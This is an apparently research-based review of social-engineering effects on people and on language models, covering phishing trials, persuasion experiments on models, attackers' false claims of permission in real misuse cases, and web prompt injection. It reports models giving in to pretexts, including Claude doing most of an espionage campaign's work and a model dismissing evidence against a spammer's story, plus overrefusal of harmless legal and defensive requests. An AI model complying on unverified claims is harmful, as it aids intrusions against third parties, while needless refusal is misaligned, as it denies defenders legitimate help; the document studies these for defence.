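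Testing the scale properly required new emails and new people, and in 2023 Dawkins and Jacobs noted in *How to Scale a Phish* that its wider use had yet to be evaluated. Rozema and Davis (2025) then used it in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, a test of anti-phishing training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Security staff rated nine emails on the scale in advance, and each employee received one at random. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

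The scale predicts clicks, but difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. Most people ignored even the hard emails, so the rating barely helps predict what any one employee will do. An attacker cares about the total, and a thousand hard emails would get about 150 clicks, compared with about 70 for a thousand easy ones. Rozema and Davis added the ratings for cues and fit into a single score, so their result can't show which of the two was responsible.

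### Pretexts written by AI

Language models can tailor an email to each recipient, which should make them dangerous if fit matters so much. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each piece of information about the recipient adds. They asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write roughly eight phishing emails for each person, using four levels of information. The first level included only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a shared project.

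The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level, about 36% at the two middle levels and 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest, with 2.3 times the odds of a stated click (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.4).

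Most of that gain seems to come from mentioning the coworker. Of the 358 emails at the highest level, 300 mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of those 300. The published percentages imply only about 12 stated clicks for the other 58 emails, or 21%, lower than the rate for emails based on the workplace alone. Whether an email mentioned the coworker depended on GPT-4o's output rather than random assignment, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it casts doubt on the idea that more personal detail always helps.

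The participants' explanations are consistent with this. They usually described personal details as convincing when the details matched their work and as suspicious when they didn't. One rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". An official or familiar sender made an email more convincing when the role was clear and plausible, but an unfamiliar or vague one raised suspicion.

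Participants commented 43 times that urgency made an email more convincing and 39 times that it made one less convincing. They were much more critical of the request itself, which an attacker can't leave out, making 123 negative comments about it and 38 positive ones.

Personalisation also changed what people said they would do when they did not intend to click. Among these responses, reporting the email, which can also protect colleagues, fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while simply deleting it rose from 14% to 20%.

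The best earlier trial, which Heiding and colleagues first reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), measured real clicks. Besides the three groups described earlier, it had a fourth that received emails written by a model with some human help. This group's click rate was 56%, only two percentage points above that of the group sent fully automated emails. The automated search found comprehensive and accurate information about recipients in 88% of cases, which may explain why human help added so little.

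If the 101 participants were split about equally among the four groups, the 95% intervals would be roughly 35% to 72% around the 54% for automated emails and for expert emails, and 4% to 30% around the control group's 12%. The tailored emails clearly did better than the control emails, but the trial was too small to establish that the model was as good as the experts, because either could have been better by 20 points.

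*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested human-written and AI-written phishing emails in a large educational organisation, making them appear to come from inside it. The AI-written emails did about as well as the human ones when the apparent sender was the recipient's supervisor, and better when the topic was timely. None of these studies shows that a model is more persuasive than a skilled fraudster, but a model that is only as persuasive would still let an attacker send tailored emails to far more people for the same money.

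### From clicks to losses

A click is only the first step in most frauds. Of the 439 people who clicked in NIST's security-token exercise, only 107 (24%) entered anything on the page that asked for their login details. Those 107 were 2.1% of everyone who received the email. Steves and colleagues think the request for credentials probably aroused suspicion. Most of these experiments counted only clicks, but a cue that doubles the number of clicks might increase the number of stolen passwords by much less.

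Surveys and laboratory tasks are further from real behaviour than field experiments are. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* notes that field experiments have consistently found older people more vulnerable to phishing, while laboratory studies disagree. In one, older people were worse at telling phishing from safe emails, and in another they were better at detecting phishing. The 37% rate of stated clicks in the study by Francia and colleagues is not comparable with the 10% rate of real clicks at the financial technology company, so the two figures don't show that AI makes phishing almost four times as effective. The ranking of different versions within a survey may be more trustworthy than the rates, but this is an assumption.

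Researchers often have good ethical reasons for choosing the weaker design. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with real phishing by asking people how suspicious the messages looked, because sending such emails to their targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Managers at the company Rozema and Davis studied ruled out very distressing stories, such as family emergencies, which are the usual pretext when a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative. The experiments are therefore least informative about some of the cruellest kinds of pressure.

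These experiments also cannot reproduce a decision about real money, because no ethics committee would let researchers take people's savings. Someone who clicks on a safety notice spends a second on it and has no reason to think they are risking anything. A victim of romance fraud makes many decisions over several months, and having paid once may make it harder to refuse the next request.

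## Experiments that apply influence techniques to language models

Experiments show that social cues in a prompt change what a language model agrees to do, but the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model and on what the researchers compared the cue with. These experiments are much easier to run than phishing simulations on employees, and they should isolate the effect of a cue better. A researcher can send a model the same request 500 times, change one sentence and send it 500 times more, without deceiving anybody or asking a company for permission.

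### Seven principles and 126,000 conversations

The best-known work began with a pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested Cialdini's seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Cialdini was a co-author. Over 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. It complied with 33% of the control prompts and 72% of the persuasive ones.

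In May 2026, Meincke and colleagues published a larger and stricter version of their experiment. They used three models that reason before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This time they didn't ask for insults, only for help in making a controlled substance. They chose six substances from US government lists, each from a different category, and excluded any for which the models always refused or always complied. The results therefore apply to borderline requests, and persuasion might have no effect on requests that a model always refuses.

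For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without the principle. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in total.

Newer models often hedge instead of simply refusing or complying, so Meincke and colleagues scored the answers on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. An answer that named some ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and one that included such details counted as full compliance. Another language model did the scoring. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked a random sample of 70 conversations. Meincke and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.73 between the human scores and the model's.

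Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. According to Dolan, the first figure counts conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity", so these rates don't measure how often a model gave a complete recipe. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes the rise as more than doubling the odds of compliance, but the two rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.9.

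The table gives the results for each principle, with the rise that the pilot found for the insult request.

| Principle | Control, 2026 | Persuasion, 2026 | Rise in points, 2026 | Rise in points, 2025 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 40 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 81 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 22 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 11 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 72 |
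| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 6 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 45 |

All seven rises in compliance in the 2026 study were statistically significant. Compliance also rose in each of the 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those rises were significant.

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, with commitment at the top and liking and reciprocity at the bottom, because the size of each effect varied a lot with how they had turned the principle into a prompt. The pilot supports their warning. Scarcity had the second-largest effect there but one of the smallest in 2026. Social proof had the smallest effect in the pilot, but its control prompt already got 90% compliance, which left almost no room for an increase.

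The reasoning models sometimes detected the influence tactics. In the liking condition, one wrote in its reasoning trace (the text it produces before its answer) that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummets when newer models detect a tactic, and that the researchers had to make some of the pressure less obvious. They compared the drop in compliance to people rebelling when they realise that someone is trying to influence them.

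### Asking for too much first

Cialdini's list of seven principles leaves out the door-in-the-face request, a technique he made famous. Someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for what they wanted all along. In his original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a real but much weaker effect.

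Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models. Each of 60 questions asked for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a certain criticism, a mild request that models still often refuse. The larger version demanded a ranking of every such institution, insisted that the ranking was objectively correct, and insulted anyone who disagreed. Jordan put each question to each model ten times per condition. Two models from other companies judged each reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both classified it that way.

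| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
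| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

The technique raised compliance in four of the five Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when Jordan asked them directly, so no one could have predicted from those rates that the technique would more than double compliance in Opus 5 and almost eliminate it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

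To find out where the difference came from, Jordan added a condition in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied more often after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, although the difference was not significant on two of them. Backing down from a larger request therefore seems to raise compliance on all nine. The models differ in how they respond after refusing any request, even an unrelated one. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5.

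Jordan then tested requests, drawn from ten public test collections, that six of the models sometimes refused. No model complied significantly more often after a retreat, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when Jordan asked directly. Most of these requests were for usable content such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions asked only for an opinion. Jordan replaced 265 requests for usable content with requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the replacements every time. The type of request affected compliance far more than the retreat did. The office workers who rated phishing emails for Francia and colleagues also judged the request itself harshly.

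### What the controls hold constant

Persuasion helped in all 21 of Meincke and colleagues' comparisons, while Jordan found that it helped in some cases, hurt in others and made little difference in the rest. The choice of baseline may explain some of this difference.

Jordan compared the door-in-the-face technique with asking directly. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic, and this alone lowered compliance with the real request on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. Because of that drop, using this condition as the control would have made the technique appear to help every model instead of giving mixed results, though only by a point or two on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 sol.

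Something like this may have happened with the matched controls of Meincke and colleagues. In their published examples, the control for commitment is the bare request, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. The controls for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity add text around the request, and the models complied with those only 19% to 25% of the time. Including the persuasive element raised compliance for these four principles to between 26% and 45%, which is still below the rate for the bare request. If the published examples are typical, users who invoked authority succeeded more often than users who told the same story without it, but less often than users who simply asked.

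The matched controls are still reasonable, since a control should resemble the treatment in everything except the principle being tested, and a bare request doesn't. But because the rise from 35% to 51% is relative to those controls, it doesn't measure how much persuasion adds to a plain request.

Compliance also varied greatly between the controls. It was 57% for the social-proof control and 19% for the liking control, a gap of 38 points, which is slightly larger than the effect of any principle. The models and the six substances were the same, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. Both versions of the social-proof prompt presented the request as part of a study, which suggests an innocent purpose. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini complied with the social-proof control 90% of the time, even though the prompt stated that very few other models had complied. That prompt also described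 the request as part of a study and gave the user's consent to the insult, either of which could have affected compliance more than the statistic did.

The persuasive version of a matched pair can also change what the model has reason to believe about the request. The social-proof treatment gave the model more information about what students usually do, which is also evidence about why this user is asking. The unity prompts replaced a stranger with a close relative, and for one substance this raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Favouritism towards one's own group could explain the increase, but the control prompt could also have made the request look worse, since a stranger who wants a controlled substance is fairly alarming.

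Commitment is the hardest technique to interpret, because the treatment adds an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier, related question. The added exchange alone probably isn't the cause, since a harmless one lowered compliance in Jordan's experiment. But after answering one such question, the model may simply continue the pattern of answering them. The experiment can't show whether this is the same as a person's wish to be consistent.

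Another difficulty is that small changes of wording can affect a model's answer even when they carry no persuasion. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 ambiguous requests, each of which could have a good or a bad purpose, and gave five wordings of each to 20 models, including Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In about 25% of cases, on average, a model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely, although all five meant the same thing. Some of this variation could be random, since most of the models do not give the same answer every time. Still, it is a reason for caution about any effect measured with only one pair of prompts.

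Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations but used essentially one pair of prompts per principle, adapted to each substance. The 500 repetitions measure the effect of a particular pair of prompts much more precisely than the effect of authority or liking in general. The phishing study with 62,000 employees had the same problem because it used only nine emails.

Accidents of wording are unlikely to explain the whole result, however. If the persuasive versions had differed from the controls only by chance, all seven would have come out ahead about once in 128 tries. That calculation assumes that the researchers fixed their prompts before they knew how the models would react, and Meincke and Shapiro's remarks to Dolan suggest that they adjusted some of them along the way. Adjusting prompts is a reasonable way to find out whether a principle can work, but it makes the average of 16 points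 harder to interpret, because a team that made fewer adjustments might have found a smaller effect.

### Harmless instructions in competition

One way to avoid these problems is to leave out forbidden requests. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, February 2026) takes this approach to study "pragmatic framing", meaning words that affect how a model interprets an instruction without changing the task.

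Geng and colleagues gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pairs of harmless instructions that contradicted each other. One pair told the model to argue both that remote work improves productivity and that it reduces productivity. Without any added phrase, the models usually tried to follow both instructions. The researchers then put a short phrase in front of the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only that instruction. They wrote 400 phrases of 3 to 19 words, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, and tested them on 50 pairs of instructions. The strategies included versions of most of Cialdini's principles, as well as guilt, role-play and direct commands to prioritize one instruction.

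In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the models followed only the second instruction about 4% of the time with no added phrase, 47% with a meaningful phrase, and 26% with meaningless placeholder text in the same position. Roughly half of the social cues' apparent influence therefore came from the mere presence of extra text.

The researchers separately tested two kinds of appeal to authority that other studies often combine. In a status claim, the user claims to have power over the model, for instance as its administrator. In an endorsement, the user says that somebody important approves of the request. Depending on the model, status claims got it to follow the chosen instruction 34% to 80% of the time, and endorsements 21% to 68%. Status claims did better on every model, by 12 to 25 percentage points, so a study that tested only status claims would report a very different figure for "authority"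 from one that tested only endorsements.

The other strategies ranked differently than in Meincke and colleagues' results. Reciprocity was the strongest strategy, averaging 63% across the five models, while social proof averaged 26%, the same as meaningless text. In the drug experiment, reciprocity had one of the two smallest effects and social proof had the third largest. At least one of these rankings must depend on the task or the wording, and probably both do. Geng and colleagues also found large differences among phrases within the same strategy, as one would expect from the instability Uppaal and colleagues measured.

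Yet the strategies ranked in much the same order across models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the five models was 0.84, and it rose to 0.92 without the smallest model. This is the best evidence so far that different models respond similarly to social cues.

This responsiveness isn't evidence that the models do anything wrong. A person given two contradictory instructions would be sensible to follow the one marked as coming from an administrator. Geng and colleagues accept that such responsiveness need not be a flaw. They also point out that their phrases are very short, so their results probably understate the effect of the stories and invented situations that make up a pretext.

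### Authority claims that cause refusals

A claim of authority can make a model more likely to refuse when the subject is sensitive. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models harmless requests about topics such as violence and crime. They added a line, as many guides to using AI advise, in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court. The line raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The increase was significant for three of the models, while the fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. On average, claiming to work for a supreme court led to more refusals than claiming to be a defence lawyer.

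The effect also appeared with real legal documents. When Kucherenko and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to extract information from passages of Swiss criminal judgments in English, it refused 19% of the requests without the supreme-court line and 69% with it. On two of the four models, the polite statement of a legal role caused more refusals of harmless requests than a line telling the model to ignore its usual restrictions.

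Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found a similar pattern in 2,390 real prompts from a student cyber-defense competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the students' permission or role and 11.6% of the others. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because students may have mentioned permission when a request looked especially bad, but refusals fell to 13.7% on the same tasks when the researchers reworded the prompts to remove these claims. They suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

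Stating a purpose can backfire in the same way. In a small test described in *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, adding that phrase to a harmless rewriting task increased refusals on two of four older models.

These findings show that authority does not always make models more compliant. They do not directly contradict the ten-point rise for authority in the drug experiment, because the models were different and the kind of authority was too. In Meincke and colleagues' published example, the authority is a famous figure in an imagined scene, and the user doesn't claim any credentials.

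### How human the response is

Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour of these models "parahuman", meaning that the models respond to social influence as people do, although they lack human experience or understanding. They regard this as a general property of language models and therefore think that existing psychological research on human persuasion should help to predict and prevent the manipulation of AI.

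The best support for this is that the effect was consistent across three companies' models, though its size is open to doubt. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model was more likely to comply with a request when told that a survey of people favoured it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. They gave no figures, but if the finding holds up, it fits their explanation well. A model that had learned from human writing how people react to other people would have been trained on very little text about how AIs react to other AIs.

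Jordan's results are hard to reconcile with the broader claim. Jordan concludes that human influence techniques carry over "one model family at a time", but even this may be too broad, because the retreat worked on four models but not on Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family. Meincke and colleagues found persuasion effective on three models, including Haiku 4.5. Jordan reports that on GPT-5 mini, which both studies used, the commitment prompts raised the share of answers that weren't refusals from 33% to 66%, while the retreat made no clear difference.

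A defender of the parahuman reading could reply that people vary too, and that a tactic also fails on people who see through it. But Jordan found no mention of any persuasion tactic in the 5,400 replies that followed a retreat, including those from models on which the retreat backfired. A reply is not a reasoning trace, so a model could have noticed the tactic without mentioning it. The effect of the request's content is a more serious problem for the parahuman reading because, as Jordan points out, no equivalent is known in people.

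Jordan's evidence also has limits. The main results come from 60 English questions that share one template, and Jordan chose the questions partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused them. The experiment ran in August 2026, and the companies can change most of these models without notice. The experiment shows that one well-established technique for influencing people does not transfer reliably to models. That is enough to refute the claim that all such techniques transfer to all models, but not the weaker claim that social cues affect what models agree to do. Social cues do have an effect, but how a cue affects people is not a dependable guide to how it will affect a given model.

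The agreement that Geng and colleagues found among models may be compatible with Jordan's reversals. Geng's instructions were harmless, so the models' training to refuse had little effect. Perhaps models learn broadly similar reactions to authority, favours and urgency from human writing, and each company's safety training then changes how those reactions affect refusals. A company that had trained its model on many false credentials could have made it suspicious in the way Kucherenko and colleagues saw, without making it less responsive to authority elsewhere. None of these studies tested this explanation. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after its safety training, with many wordings of each cue and with the bare request as one of the controls.

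## False identities and claims of permission given to deployed models

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts. Most of what is known about real attackers' prompts comes from the companies that run the models and from security firms that recover attackers' files. In the cases they have published, people who want help breaking into computers usually pose as people who do such work legitimately. Their prompts contain little of the urgency or threat found in phishing emails.

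The pose is plausible because many people have legitimate reasons to attack computer systems. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission. Many also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Students and professionals practise in capture-the-flag competitions, where they break into systems the organisers set up for the purpose. A model that refused to help with all such work would be of little use to the people who defend computers.

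### Contestants, students and researchers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised. Gemini declined, replying that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the attacker kept using the story for several weeks.

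This is the closest published case to a controlled comparison, because the same attacker made a similar request with and without the pretext. But it is a single conversation, and the earlier refusal or the new wording alone could have changed the answer, as happened in the experiments by Jordan and by Uppaal and colleagues. The attacker kept using the story, which may be better evidence that it worked.

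An Iranian state-sponsored group, which Google calls TEMP.Zagros, told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project or that it was writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not say how often these stories succeeded. The group also made the mistake of asking Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's own control server, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

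### A role for the attacker and a role for the model

Reports on misuse often use the word "persona" both for an attacker's claim about who they are, such as a security researcher, and for a role they tell the model to play, such as a security expert. Only the claim can be a false identity in the sense a fraud investigator would recognise, because telling the model to play a role is an instruction, which cannot be true or false.

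Google's reports from 2026 tend to merge the persona given to the model with the user's claims about who they are or what they are doing. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT31, a Chinese group that gave Gemini an expert persona and also claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool, when it was looking for weaknesses in specific American targets. The May edition describes a group called UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, among other roles. Google's example of such a prompt also presents the user's own work as an audit, and the report classes the combination as "persona-driven jailbreaking".

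A claim about the user and an expert role assigned to the model could work for different reasons. The claim gives the model a reason to think the request is legitimate. The role may serve only to get a better answer, which is why many ordinary users assign one. Google's reports do not show whether Gemini would have helped with the role alone, the claim alone or neither. Testing the same request with the role, the claim, both and neither could show this.

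The May report also describes Android malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt, which gives the model a harmless persona but makes no claim about the user. The prompt asks Gemini to analyse the layout of a phone's screen. Google says the persona is meant to get past the safety filters. Google may be right, but the task looks so ordinary that the persona might not have been needed.

Claims about the user also differ in what they would justify if they were true.

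| What the attacker supplies | Example | What it would justify if true |
|---|---|---|
| An identity | A student or researcher | An interest in the subject, but no access to anyone's system |
| A permission | The owner of a server, or a tester the owner has hired | An attack on that system, within agreed limits |
| A setting | A capture-the-flag competition | An attack on a practice system |
| A role for the model | A security auditor | Nothing, because it is an instruction |

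Being a student does not give someone the right to break into a stranger's server. A model that helps attack a live system because the user claims to be a student has made a mistake, even if the claim is true.

### Spies who posed as defenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that relied heavily on claims of permission. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates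 that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic calls the operators' story "role-play" and says it was the key to convincing Claude. The term is ambiguous here too, since the operators were the ones playing a role. The story may well have been the key, but the division into tasks could also explain why Claude complied. If each task looked like routine security work, Claude might have done many of them for a user who claimed nothing. Google noticed something similar in another piece of malware, whose fixed prompt to Gemini would probably not seem malicious out of context.

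The handful of successful intrusions out of 30 does not show how often Claude complied, because an intrusion can fail even if Claude complied with the request. The target may have good defences, or the model may make mistakes. Claude sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work.

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so the group's wording does not seem to have exposed it. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human tester could type.

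### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Google and Anthropic report mainly on what they catch on their own systems. For *Keep going bro, you've got this* (4 August 2026), Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, instead studied the prompt histories that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers that run them. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The files can therefore include conversations that no model company noticed.

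Talos calls its collection "significant" but does not give the number of logs, attackers or requests. It chose the cases it describes to show the range of what it found, so they are not a representative sample. It found no sophisticated tricks for deceiving the models, and says that "most of the time" a plain claim of permission was enough. Claims to own the target were among the most common. Talos also found many successful appeals to capture-the-flag competitions and bug bounties. But it did not count the claims or the successes, so there is no compliance rate to compare with the experiments.

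The cases themselves are more informative. The table covers seven of them.

| User | Claim | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Testing the protection of a home network | Built the basic tool, then objected |
| Bulk emailer | The recipients were former users of the sender's own site | Objected, then withdrew the objection |
| Builder of a scam chatbot | A professional tester whose targets had all given approval | Helped with the project |
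| Chinese-speaking operator | A capture-the-flag competition | Carried out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions |
| Portuguese-speaking tester | Ownership of the site or server, or a penetration test | Refused some requests and carried out others |
| Apparent novice | A bug bounty | Often asked for proof, but sometimes gave way when the user repeated the claim |
| Apparently honest researcher | A private bug bounty with written limits | Cooperated |

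Models objected at some point in four of these seven cases. They also objected in an eighth, in which a Spanish-speaking attacker had given an agent the persona of a "black-hat" (criminal) hacker. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade the model, then switched to an uncensored one, which lacked the usual trained refusals. The persona gave the model a role but no reason to think the work was permitted. One case cannot show that a role is less effective than a claim of permission, but this result is what one would expect if the claim is the main reason models comply.

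The models resisted more often than Talos's summary might suggest, though often too late or too weakly to matter. The builder of the flooding tool, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, kept insisting that they were the builder's own virtual machines. The model pushed back repeatedly, but only after delivering the basic tool.

In the bulk emailer's case, the model first objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the planned message was close to phishing. The sender replied that the recipients were old users of a site the sender had run, and the model then concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". The model had evidence against the sender's claim. The names of the mailing lists pointed to other companies, and the sender had elsewhere described the lists as separate outside audiences. The model came up with its own innocent explanation for the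 names.

Some attackers store the claim instead of repeating it in each conversation. The builder of the scam chatbot wrote it into the assistant's saved memory, where it applied to every later session. The November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. In such systems, the claim may be stored in a settings file, where a detector that reads only the latest message could miss it.

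Talos also mentions that the Chinese-speaking operator frequently encouraged the assistant. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* remarks that "bro" appears in the attackers' prompts more often than one might expect. Friendly encouragement might count as liking in Cialdini's scheme, but nothing in the post shows that it made a difference.

### Cases without a denominator

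Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. Such a report may omit attackers whose cover stories were good enough to escape detection, which would make pretexts look less effective than they are. It may also omit attackers whose stories failed immediately, because refusals are less interesting to report, and this would make pretexts look more effective than they are. Outsiders cannot tell which omission has the larger effect.

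Talos's collection partly avoids the first problem but has its own bias. It contains attackers who were careless enough to expose their files, and it probably overrepresents those who got what they wanted, since attackers whom a model keeps refusing will leave a short log or go elsewhere.

The companies have interests too. A model's developer may prefer to say that attackers deceived its model rather than that the model would have helped anyone who asked. Cisco sells security products, so alarming findings help its business. These interests are a reason to be careful with words like "convinced", which imply that the writer knows why a model complied, but they are not a reason to doubt the logs.

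That question remains open even in Talos's successful cases, because there is usually no record of the same request without the claim. Some of the models may have complied despite the claim, since mentioning permission was associated with more refusals in the study by Campbell and colleagues. Model companies presumably already have records that could help settle this, and they could publish how often claims of permission appear in accounts they ban for hacking and in ordinary accounts that ask about security.

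### Honest testers say the same things

Google acknowledges that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless if a real contestant had written them. Talos similarly found it hard to tell whether users who said they were testers had a client or had invented one to get the model's help, even though it could read their logs afterward and without time pressure.

The logs from the Portuguese-speaking tester cover 64 sessions. Some evidence suggests real consulting work, including work in a test environment and a report attributed to a security company. But the tester also acknowledged that one server did not belong to the target, and the logs contain later password attacks on it. The tester may have been a criminal with a good cover story or a real consultant who exceeded the client's permission. A model that saw only one session would have had much less evidence to judge by.

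The apparently honest researcher in the table gave the model a far more detailed account. The instructions listed the systems the company had opened to testing, the domains it had put off limits, the kinds of testing it allowed and what it paid for each class of flaw. The restrictions are the most reassuring part. Any attacker can claim permission, but a list of forbidden targets makes the model less useful to someone who wants to attack everything. An attacker with one victim in mind could still copy the format and list that victim as a permitted target.

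A model usually can't check a user's identity or permission, because it has little beyond the user's text. The Clorox help desk could at least have called the employee back on a known number. In some of Talos's logs, models asked for a link to the bounty programme or for a written agreement. A link can show that a programme exists, but not that the user is following its rules, and a written agreement is easy to forge. A reliable check would have to happen outside the conversation.

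Suppose that honest testers say they have permission in 60% of their requests and attackers do so in 20%. The claim is then three times as common among honest testers, and a model would be right to give it some weight. But once attackers learn that the claim works, they can raise their share to 60% by typing one more sentence, and the claim no longer helps the model tell the two groups apart. The attacker who claimed to be a capture-the-flag contestant after Gemini refused a request made this change within a single conversation.

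If models stop accepting such claims, they will also refuse to help some honest defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this the "safety penalty" and gives the example of a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during which the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data.

Even a true claim of identity may not show that a request is legitimate. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an extortionist, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters group, who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, this person could have honestly told a model that they were a bug hunter and shown the payments as proof.

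## Instructions planted in web pages and emails for AI agents

Unlike the attackers whose prompts Talos recovered, someone who plants instructions in a web page usually can't argue when a model objects. They write the text in advance, often without knowing which model will read it or what its user has asked for, so one might expect them to compensate with a convincing story.

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether planted instructions use social engineering. One found that 99% of planted instructions order the model to drop its current task. The other classified 85% of its cases as social engineering. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers found their cases and how they defined social engineering.

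### Fifteen thousand injections on the public web

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. To make their list of 3,963 phrases, they collected examples from earlier research and news reports, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and swapped in synonyms. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

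Injections were rare, appearing in about one in 124,000 Common Crawl pages. Even though the researchers searched for blatant phrases, only 12,075 of the 27,860 Common Crawl matches (43%) were real injections. The rest included tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

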